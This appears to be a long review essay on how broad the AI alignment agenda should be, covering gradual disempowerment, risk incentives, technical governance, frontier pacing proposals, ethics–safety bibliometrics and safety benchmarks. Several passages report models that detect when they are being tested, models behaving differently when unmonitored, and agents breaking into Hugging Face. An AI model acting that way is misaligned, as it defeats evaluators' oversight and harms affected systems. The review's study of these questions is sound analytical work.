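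Most of the remedies Korinek and Balwit discuss are for governments to adopt. A law could require companies to assess an AI system's effects on other people, as builders of highways and airports often have to assess effects on the environment. A tax on excessive automation could pay for support for workers who lose their jobs, and they prefer the tax to a ban.

They also want society to impose some norms directly on AI systems, which would give engineers more to do. An engineer can test whether a lending model follows a rule against bias, and testing a model is easier than checking the separate decisions of many loan officers. An equivalent rule for jobs is hard to think of, because the only way to train the telephone company's agent not to replace anyone is to make it worse at answering the phone.

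### When the economy no longer needs people

Losing a tenth of jobs would be a painful but familiar kind of problem. Kulveit, Douglas, David Krueger and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the process could end with people permanently losing control of their future, even if no AI system rebels.

Economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter even more that these systems can't run without people. A café sells coffee that people like because people have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, consumer spending was about 70% of the US economy, and workers' share of national income had been around 60% for over a century. States have also needed taxpayers, soldiers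 and educated workers, which gave even autocrats a reason to build schools.

If AI does the work more cheaply, this dependence weakens. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions lose business to companies that don't. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, so firms have less reason to make what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens less, as some oil states do now. All of this can happen without anyone planning it, even if each AI system follows its instructions correctly.

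One remedy is for the government to tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then depend on the state for their income just as the state stopped depending on them for tax revenue. AI companies would also have a strong incentive to spend some of their growing wealth on lobbying against the tax.

They distinguish a relative loss of power from an absolute one. In the relative version, people might be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of economic activity. In the absolute version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and some people can't afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

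The argument is mostly theoretical, and the history behind it leaves room for doubt. Retired people in democracies do little paid work and don't serve in armies, yet politicians court them because they vote. This suggests that formal rights can protect people who are no longer economically useful. But retired people live in countries where people still staff the police and the civil service, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens when people lose those jobs too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for their shared assumption of uninterrupted technological progress.

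Whether gradual disempowerment is an alignment problem depends on what has to be aligned. Kulveit and colleagues call any system, including an economy, aligned to the extent that it satisfies what people want. Every AI system in their scenario could be aligned by Christiano's definition. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

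The research they propose needs economists, political scientists and sociologists at least as much as engineers. They want statistics that measure AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, and that count how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems. They would track how complicated new laws are, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them. They suggest limits on what AI systems may own or decide, but expect these to be stopgaps, because every limit sacrifices some profit and countries that refuse to adopt it may gain an advantage.

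One proposal, from Kulveit and colleagues, is much closer to ordinary alignment work. They would like people to have AI delegates that argue for their interests and can keep up with other AI systems. A delegate would be useless unless it was trying to do what its owner wanted, so intent alignment would be part of the solution, though it can't solve the problem alone. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from widespread use of AI to people who can't afford to live, and places much of the remedy "downstream", in how society adopts AI and whether society meets people's basic needs.

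### Which questions about work need machine learning

Anwar and colleagues raise questions about forecasting disruption to work, helping displaced workers and designing tools that support people. These questions call for different kinds of expertise, and the evidence on employment so far helps to explain why.

That evidence is thin. The Gartner survey, in which about a fifth of customer service leaders reported cutting staff because of AI, covers only one occupation, which is unusually exposed to AI. The survey relies on managers' accounts of their own decisions, and it doesn't measure changes in wages or how many people companies would otherwise have hired.

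Even much better figures might not settle the argument about disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which AI takes over a growing share of tasks. Wages rise at first, then collapse some time before AI can do everything. This can happen because cheap AI can make the remaining human work more valuable, until too many people are competing for too few tasks. If wages hold up in 2026, that would therefore be consistent with both an ordinary new technology and the early part of this pattern.

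To tell these apart, people need to know which tasks AI will still be unable to do in a few years and how fast that list is shrinking. Machine learning researchers are well placed to study this. Economists can work out how companies and wages would respond, but if they assume models will stay as they are, their forecasts may be out of date before publication.

According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Anthropic has proposed helping displaced workers through capital accounts, wage insurance, tax incentives and a larger safety net. Wage insurance generally pays part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. A machine learning researcher has no more authority than any other voter on how much of the loss it should cover, or for how long.

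Designing systems that help workers falls in between. An engineer can build a tool that advises call centre employees, but a company can still choose one that replaces them. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open question how to distinguish AI that augments people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. Detailed records of how businesses use models over time could help researchers make progress on this. AI companies hold many of those records, so outsiders would need permission or a law that gave them access.

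An alignment agenda could therefore sensibly include forecasts of what models will be able to do and research on tools that keep people involved. Listing unemployment policy too would not bring in anyone who knows how to work on it.

### A billion dollars against one in a million

Governance is harder to leave to other experts, because bad governance affects which AI systems companies build and how carefully they build them. Krueger's point in *Sociotechnical AI safety* that safety is a common good applies here, because a company that makes its AI less likely to cause a catastrophe pays for something that benefits everyone in the world.

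Partial success at alignment can increase risk. Companies have little reason to deploy a badly aligned system, since it doesn't do anything useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful before it becomes trustworthy, and companies are strongly tempted to deploy it. Krueger calls this the "ditch of danger". Suppose better training halves the chance of a disaster from each copy of a system, and companies respond by running ten times as many copies. The total risk is roughly five times as high as before. It would fall again only with enough further progress.

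Krueger gives an example in which a system would earn its owner $1 billion and has a one in a million chance of killing everybody. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. If a government valued each life at $10 million, the expected loss would be $80 billion, or 80 times the profit. The owner's accounts would include none of this loss. Even if the owner counted the risk to their own life at the same value, their expected loss would be $10, compared with a profit of $1 billion.

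Krueger would like to think that he wouldn't deploy such a system, but he says that if systems like it exist, everyone will probably die very quickly. That is too pessimistic if the risk is exactly one in a million per launch, because it would take nearly 700,000 launches with independent risks to bring the chance of catastrophe to 50%. But at a risk of one in a thousand, about 700 launches would be enough, and the owner's incentive would hardly change. The risk to the owner's own life would add $10,000 to the cost, which is still trivial.

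Alignment research could help here by improving the odds. At one in a billion, the expected deaths would fall to eight. The research could also help people estimate the odds, which Krueger's example assumes but nobody can calculate for a real system. If researchers made safe systems cheaper to build, owners would give up less by choosing them.

None of this would make the owner take into account the risk to the other 8 billion people. A law could, for example by granting the company a licence only if it shows that the risk is low enough. Lawsuits are much less useful for this danger, because no one would be left to sue if the company killed everybody, and it might be unable to pay for the damage from a smaller disaster.

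Recent events partly support Krueger. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) credits OpenAI with pausing its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests, after it found that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. In those tests, Astra detected around half the time that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez also points out that in 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. The pause shows that a company will sometimes slow down voluntarily for safety, but the framework change suggests that this might not last long once a rival stops doing the same.

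In another argument, which doesn't involve an accident, Krueger asks what would happen if everybody woke up tomorrow a thousand times smarter. Many people would start to exploit flaws in laws and customs that survive today because nobody is clever enough to use them. AI systems that faithfully serve their users could have much the same effect. If they served only their developer, one company's chief executive would have that advantage over everyone else. Krueger accepts that society might adapt if the change were smooth enough. How smooth it is depends partly on how fast companies release new systems, which is a matter of governance.

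### Tools for people who make rules

Governance needs some technical work. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "technical AI governance" for technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. This work can show where a rule is needed, help officials choose between possible rules, or make a rule enforceable.

Reuel and colleagues list verifying how people use computing power as an open problem. Suppose several countries agree that nobody may train a model above a certain size. Inspectors can visit a data centre and count the chips, but they also need to know whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. Researchers would have to find ways to classify the work and verify the classification, ideally without reading the customers' data. Reuel and colleagues warn that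 hardware that reports on its own use could also help a government spy on legitimate users.

Another problem is how to give auditors access to a model. If auditors can only send it questions, they may be misled, because a model that detects that it is being tested may give better answers than usual. Auditors who can also examine the model's internal workings have more evidence. But each additional person with that kind of access increases the risk of theft, and Reuel and colleagues note that broad access may conflict with security. Researchers could reduce the conflict by making question-and-answer tests more reliable, or by letting outsiders study a model without being able to copy it.

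In both cases the tool leaves the main decisions open. A method for verifying the size of a training run doesn't determine the legal limit, and an auditor who finds a dangerous fault still needs somebody with the power to stop the release. Reuel and colleagues don't judge which rules are desirable, and they say that solving every problem on their list would not solve AI governance.

They also distinguish their field from alignment, because it aims to support governance rather than make AI systems safer directly. The distinction affects who should do the work. They sort their problems by the reader's background, including cryptography, cybersecurity and hardware engineering as well as machine learning. A chip designer may have more to contribute to verifying a treaty than someone who trains chatbots. Governance tools pass Wei Dai's test for what AI researchers should care about, but an agenda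 that includes them would need to involve more than the usual alignment researchers.

### Who sets the pace

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools of this kind, "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that society may need the option to buy time, and that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. This is close to Krueger's argument, but the employees making it included senior scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

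Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this was a request to prepare for a possible slowdown, not to begin one. People could therefore sign without agreeing on much else. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes signatories' comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped the governance part would not become excessive.

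Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter and went further in September, when he called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for companies to slow how fast they improve their models. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to advance alignment. In this proposal, governance is a way to give technical researchers enough time.

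On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* and La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* summarise them. As the table shows, each principle combines questions that researchers could study with decisions that research can't settle.

| Principle | What researchers could study | What somebody has to decide |
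|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments before companies train, use or release advanced models | How to estimate the chance of serious harm | How much risk is acceptable |
| Independent testing, with power to block unsafe models | Whether models behave the same in tests as in real use | Who can block a model, and who hears an appeal |
| Outside evaluators inside companies, with access like an employee's | What evaluators need to see to find hidden faults | Which trade secrets a company may withhold |
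| A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to build its successor | How much the model speeds up research, and how to verify the wait | How long to wait, and who is exempt |
| Safeguards that companies must have before their models pass set levels of capability | Which measurements predict dangerous abilities | Where to set the levels |

Researchers can study how much more dangerous faster progress is. But no experiment could establish that the wait should be 60 days, because the right length also depends on how much people are willing to give up for safety, including medical treatments that would arrive later. Anthropic has chosen a 14-day wait for its own models as an experiment and has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. A legislature would have to set a rule for every company.

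The United States has hardly begun to make such rules. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation has largely stalled. This could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, although the White House may resist.

Some critics think the proposals are too weak. Common Dreams quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman whose bill with Senator Bernie Sanders would ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". AI safety experts in the same article argue that Amodei's plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely.

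In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts it has enough force. He can't see how to specify a risk report that a company couldn't game. Major developers already test their models, but he sees no guarantee that the results would stop a release. He also thinks companies have given their embedded evaluators less access than they promised, to protect their intellectual property. Better methods could make a report harder to game, but only a legal penalty would give a company a strong reason not to try.

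Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. The answer would separate a worry about China from a judgment about whether the benefits of AI are worth the risk. Alignment researchers can inform that judgment, but they have no special right to make it for everyone.

Other critics distrust the motive or the method. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, a commentary on Amodei's September essay, cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries tend to acquire the regulation that governs them. It also raises a technical problem with limiting how fast AI improves itself. The 1963 test ban treaty exempted underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. Later agreements limited missiles, which satellites can count. Nobody can yet measure from outside how fast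 a company's AI is improving its successor. Until somebody solves this verification problem, which Reuel and colleagues describe, a government could agree to the limit but couldn't check that others were keeping it.

There may be no agreement to check. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Chinese leader Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook".

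The New Indian Express examines this difficulty using a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model's four parameters are the capability gap, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to expect more harm from a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. Amodei's September plan relied heavily on restricting chips.

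If the model is right, alignment researchers could influence the politics by producing convincing evidence that developers can't control their systems, since that evidence would change what a rival government expects to lose. One reason for caution is Krueger's point that scientists have agreed about climate change for roughly 40 years without governments solving it, and they don't yet agree about the dangers of AI.

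## How separate AI ethics and AI safety are

Suppose a bank's AI model turns down too many loan applicants from one part of a city. A safety researcher would probably look for a badly specified objective, such as a score meant to measure default risk that measures something else. An ethics researcher would probably look at the decades of lending decisions in the training data and ask whose interests the objective served. Roytburg and Miller trace the two communities' different ideas of alignment partly to these different diagnoses.

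Much of the dispute about scope also follows from these differing views of what causes the harm. An agenda that leaves out bank regulation can still address the cause if the fault is in the objective, but not if it is in the history of lending.

The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* raises the ethics community's question about intent alignment. It calls the idea "deceptively convenient" because it assumes that the intent is known, clear and uncontested. It also argues that companies' alignment methods are suspiciously well suited to building better products, and compares them to focus groups. That is a fair description of how companies train chatbots to be helpful, but it fits less well with research on models that behave differently when their inputs suggest they are unmonitored, which was closer to what Christiano had in mind.

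### What each community says about the other

Ethics researchers' main complaint is that talk of future catastrophes distracts from present harms. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) published a reply by the researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They objected that the letter directed attention to imagined "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms already happening. Their examples were the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.

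*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out a formal version of the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. The main premise is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, lets companies turn public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about the future. The argument concludes that if it does all this, it is a distraction.

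The paper found no evidence that talk of extinction risk caused the investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the rush to build similar systems then worried people. More money could also pay for work on the harms that concern AI ethics and those that concern AI safety. Many academics, politicians and members of civil society signed the best-known statement on extinction risk alongside executives. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, but readers can check these points.

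A lack of evidence that talk of extinction is a distraction doesn't show that it isn't one. An experiment has tested its effect on the public, but DAIR was also worried about regulators and computing professionals, whose time is limited. DAIR's description of the risks as imaginary has become harder to defend since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Its complaint about priorities still holds, because work on a real future risk can take time away from work on a present one.

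Safety researchers complain that calls for justice are hard to turn into engineering, which Roytburg and Miller call the "scoping argument". An engineer told to make a model "inclusive" doesn't know what to change in its training. The complaint also comes from inside the ethics community. *Closing the Gap*, a personal newsletter by bradleclerc, cites Luke Munn's 2023 paper "The uselessness of AI ethics".

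This complaint is wrong about much ethics research, though right about some. Ethics researchers have, for instance, worked out the mathematics of trade-offs between fairness and accuracy and designed standard documents that describe a model and its data. DAIR's demands are also quite specific, but they are directed at legislators. A company can obey a law that requires it to disclose its training data, but not by changing the model. Where the complaint is right, it is often a reason to give the problem to someone other than an engineer, as the division view recommends.

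### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the divide between AI safety and AI ethics by searching 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classified a paper as purely safety or purely ethics if it contained only that field's keywords, and as mixed if it contained both. They classified authors in the same way, using all of each author's papers.

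They then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together. They report that 83.1% of the links connected authors in the same community, whom they describe as "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

That description can't be right, because Roytburg and Miller themselves counted 51% of these authors as mixed, 27% as purely safety and 22% as purely ethics. The 83.1% seems to come from a calculation with only two groups, safety and ethics. They report that 73.5% of safety authors' links were with other safety authors, and 68.2% of ethics authors' links were with other ethics authors. For every 100 links between the two groups, that makes about 277 links among safety authors and 214 among ethics authors, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, are within a group.

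Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they handled mixed authors, but their calculation must have put at least some of them on one side or the other. Purely safety authors have never written a paper with an ethics keyword, and vice versa, so the two groups can't have written papers together. Without mixed authors, every link would stay within a community, but about 17% of the links cross the divide.

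The figure also needs a comparison with chance. If authors chose collaborators at random, about 50% of links would stay within a group given two groups of similar size, or about 38% given three groups in the proportions above (0.27² + 0.22² + 0.51²). The figure seems to be based on two groups, so 50% is the better baseline. Against that baseline, links between the groups are about a third as common as they would be by chance.

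Even this probably overstates people's preference for their own side. Authors are labeled based on their papers, so two people who write a safety paper together both become more likely to count as safety authors. Co-authors would tend to share a label even if they had chosen each other at random. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels among authors, but shuffling breaks the connection between labels and papers, so it can't correct for this bias.

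The 51% figure is also uncertain, because a single keyword from the other list is enough to classify an author as mixed, and the lists overlap. "AI transparency" is a safety keyword and "transparency" an ethics one, so one phrase could match both. Putting governance and job automation under ethics and dual use under safety also assumes an answer to the dispute about scope. An agenda that covered both dual use and jobs, as Anwar and colleagues' does, would count as a mixture of two fields.

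### A few people in the middle

Roytburg and Miller also looked at the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, and found that 88.1% of these chains passed through the best-connected 5% of authors. The well-known version of this finding is that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the communities, but their results table shows that the 5% are authors, not papers.

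The share was 86.4% when they shuffled the labels, so nearly all of the concentration that makes this sound fragile is a feature of the network as a whole, in which a few prolific people write with many others. Research on safety alone seems to have a similar structure. *What holds AI safety together?*, in which social science PhD students analyzed 200 safety papers, found that a small group of researchers with several affiliations held that network together.

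bradleclerc writes that connectivity between the communities falls to zero without the top 1% of these authors. What falls to zero is the share of chains that pass through the top 1%, once Roytburg and Miller have removed the 100 best-connected people. The same happens with shuffled labels, and other chains still connect the communities.

Chains of up to five steps connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. They connect 23.6% of pairs of safety authors but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors, so ethics authors are connected to each other less often than to safety authors. Part of the apparent separation between the two groups may therefore be due to weak connections among ethics authors.

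The study shows that the AI ethics and AI safety communities write together less than they could. It leaves out preprints, journals and forums, and it can't detect people who read each other's work without writing together.

### Whether papers address the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what papers contain instead of who wrote them. They gave each of 3,555 papers two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions, or the tensions between the fields. Integration measures how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. Counting 1 and 2 as low, the scores give four modes:

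| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | What such a paper might do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 95.4% of the total | Study how to defend a model against attack, without discussing ethics research |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | Set out both fields' concerns side by side, without discussing where they conflict |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | Use a safety method to study whose values a model should follow |
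| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | Argue that fear of losing control of AI obscures harms from systems already in use |

GPT-6 Luna, a language model, read the papers in full and scored them, giving quotations and reasons for its scores. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out of this part of the analysis 19 papers whose full text the model did not read. They then scored 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes and 100 that it had classified as disengaged.

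Their agreement with the model was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores if they found the reasons convincing. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but the revised scores are not an independent check on the model because its reasons influenced them.

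The counts for the rare modes are therefore uncertain. If the model mislabeled just 3% of the papers it called disengaged, about 100 more papers would belong in the rare modes, which is a lot compared with the 163 it put there. The disengaged share is more certain, since it would still be more than 90% of papers.

But a paper can be labelled "disengaged" even if it works on the other field's topics, because such work doesn't count as engagement under the model's instructions. An ethics paper about training chatbots on human feedback gets the lowest engagement score unless it discusses safety research as a field. About 25% of ethics papers and 40% of safety papers refer to the other field, mostly in passing. Most papers in any subject address a narrow problem rather than relations with neighbouring fields, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't compare ethics and safety with another pair of fields,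 so it is unclear whether 95.4% is unusual.

Confrontation makes up 1.48% of ethics papers but 0.34% of safety papers, while coexistence and bridging, also rare, are both about twice as common among safety papers. This fits the complaints each field makes about the other. Ethics researchers who think safety takes attention away from urgent harms have a reason to attack it in print, whereas safety researchers who merely find ethics vague can ignore it.

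Both studies sort papers or authors into two camps. In *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas call the opposition between ethics and safety a false binary and describe the communities as overlapping. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that their division is a simplification. They also set aside "sociotechnical AI safety", which Lazar and Nelson argued for, although they consider it a natural candidate for bridging the fields. If this excluded some of the papers most likely to bridge them, the count of 59 is too low.

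### The problems they share

Value alignment is one of the main subjects on which the two fields both cooperate and disagree. Methods for learning what people want appear in about a quarter of bridging papers and more than a third of confronting papers, but in only a tenth of disengaged papers. Bridging papers use these methods to study whose values a system should follow, while confronting papers express doubt that anyone can combine contested values into a single target. Even more bridging and confronting papers, about 44% of each, discuss catastrophic risk, including how to frame it and how much priority it deserves.

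Researchers in both fields are also interested in governance, in explaining how models reach their decisions, and in misuse, which ethics researchers now study more than they used to. Both groups doubt what tests of AI systems prove. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they are meant to measure, and safety researchers have found that a tool meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true may be detecting whether the sentence contains the word "not". The fields overlap much less on AI's effects on work, as studies of labour conditions are far more prominent in ethics research.

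About a fifth of disengaged papers deal with technical robustness, but none of the 59 bridging papers do. The gap may be a missed opportunity, or there may be little to bridge when the question is how to stop someone from tampering with a model.

The two literatures have grown more alike, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be part of the reason, since they make all scientific prose sound similar.

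### Repair or division of labour

Supporters of inclusion would treat the separation as a fault that a broad agenda could help repair. Their best evidence is that a safeguard can work by one field's standard and do harm by the other's. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research showing that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models have biased the models against marginalised groups, a harm that a team measuring only toxicity would have missed while reporting a success. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want systematic studies of how the two fields' safeguards interact. Such studies would be a sensible addition to an alignment agenda because they concern the side effects of alignment methods.

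Roytburg and Miller propose a shared benchmark that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to get around its safeguards and treats different groups fairly. They also suggest using tools for looking inside models to audit them for bias, and creating conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together. Such tracks would certainly increase the number of links across the divide, but we could not then use that number to judge whether the researchers had anything to gain from each other.

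They also worry that each community gives policymakers an incomplete idea of alignment. For example, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics covers fairness in detail but omits long-term catastrophic risks. Someone who favours dividing the work could answer that separate documents can cover the two subjects, as long as governments read both.

The separation may also have causes that a research agenda can't change. bradleclerc argues that it comes from funding, with a few technology fortunes paying for most independent safety research and progressive foundations and universities paying for ethics. In his example, a researcher who wants to use safety tools to study racial bias in a model fits neither side's grant programmes. He gives no case of a funder rejecting such a proposal, so his explanation is a plausible guess. If he is right, adding the topic to a list of open problems would do little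 until somebody funded it.

Some distance between AI ethics and AI safety may be useful. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging the two, but they accept that confrontation or separation may work better where bridging would weaken the governance of AI. For instance, an outside critic's audit of a company's model may be more credible if none of the company's safety staff co-wrote it.

Neither study measures whether joint work produces better results. Roytburg and Miller count links and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify texts, so a poor joint paper counts as much as an excellent one. To find out, a funder could give the same model to several teams, some from one field and some from both, and compare the faults each team finds with those users later report.

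## Whether a broad remit costs focus or wins support

People who want a narrow agenda predict that a broad one will dilute technical work, because almost anything can then count as safety research. Those who want a broad agenda predict that it will win support by making the field more relevant to the public and to governments. Most of the evidence on both predictions is indirect.

### What safety tests measure

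The best-known evidence on dilution comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which examines whether common safety benchmarks measure anything other than how capable a model is. The title refers to presenting an advance in general ability as an advance in safety.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on its results on 12 ordinary tests, such as school mathematics and medical questions. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, which captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, which compares how the two rank the models. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other.

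The table shows some of the results. A higher score on a benchmark always means a safer model. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.4 as low. The capability tests correlated with each other at about 0.68 on average.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages (used in research on supervising very capable models) | 0.89 |
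| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer ("alignment") | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts meant to get around its safeguards | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | It doesn't fill gaps in a story with stereotypes | −0.37 |
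| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability, including the tests labelled "alignment" but not the main bias tests. A company can expect a larger model to score better on MT-Bench, but it can't count on that model being less biased. These results are evidence against the worry that social topics will let in work that isn't really about safety.

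This doesn't mean that intent alignment is really capability research. MT-Bench and the similar Chatbot Arena give high scores to answers that people like, so a model secretly working against its users could do very well on both. Christiano's definition concerns what a model is trying to do, which neither test measures.

The problem is often the choice of metric, not the topic. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. Ren and colleagues measured it in two ways on the same questions. The Brier score correlated with plain accuracy at over 0.95, but root-mean-square calibration error did so at only 0.20. A bias benchmark can have the same problem. BBQ pairs its ambiguous questions with a second set in which the text supplies the missing information, so answering the second set is largely a matter of reading well (a correlation of 0.77). The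 BBQ paper presents that set as a comparison for the ambiguous questions, but Google DeepMind has still reported it as a safety result.

The paper is therefore an argument against loose definitions of safety and has little bearing on governance research. A study of who should pay for an accident, for example, has no score that rises with a developer's computing power. Ren and colleagues do say that the "safety" label attracts unsuitable work, because people assume that anything from a well-known safety team is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants. A broader label probably leaves more room for this, but "alignment" had the same problem while covering much less. Ren and colleagues also harshly criticize alignment theory, calling it counterproductive as a guide to machine learning research because its verbal arguments predict such correlations badly.

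*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined tests of AI agents and found that the correlation between capability and safety depended heavily on which models were included. It was −0.45 across the first 21 models, meaning that the more capable ones tended to be less safe, but 0.07 across the 19 added later and −0.16 across all 40. Among models from the same organisation, the correlations varied in sign and averaged near zero. This sensitivity to the choice of models is a reason for caution about the 2024 figures too, which came from 26 models that are now very old.

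*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks for the same capability tend to rank models similarly, while benchmarks for the same safety concept don't. Because a concept like fairness may have several parts, the paper doesn't conclude that the safety tests are badly made. Still, when tests rank models differently, a developer who can choose among them can report the one that makes its model look best.

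*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that safety is harder to measure because a safety test has to judge potential harm, which depends on users and circumstances as well as on the model. GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2, for example, because GPT-2 couldn't help design a weapon. If so, people who write safety tests need some of the social knowledge that a narrow agenda leaves to others. But none of these studies compares teams with broad and narrow remits, so they don't show whether breadth makes technical researchers less productive.

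### A word stretched on purpose

Krueger says people worried about extinction deliberately broadened the term "AI safety" around 2015. He saw the result when he became a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute. His fellow research director, Yarin Gal, applied the broader term to himself but not the later, narrower "AI existential safety".

On this account, both predictions came partly true. The broad term made room for people like Gal, but the original group no longer had a name of its own. A narrow term might not have helped for long, though. Krueger recalls a researcher who recently claimed to do only alignment, not the "crazy" safety work, although a few years earlier "alignment" had been the term more closely tied to extinction.

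Krueger also thinks that early safety work on racial and gender bias in language models made it easier for opponents to dismiss the whole field as "woke", which led parts of the field to rebrand as "AI security". He isn't sure how well the attack has worked. The obvious places to look for its effects are the British and American institutes, which both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025.

### Whether worries compete

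A broad agenda can win support only if concern about one kind of harm doesn't drive out concern about another. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 members of the public. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

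Depending on their group, participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms such as bias, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

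The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 in the same two experiments, although the smaller rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple hypothesis tests.

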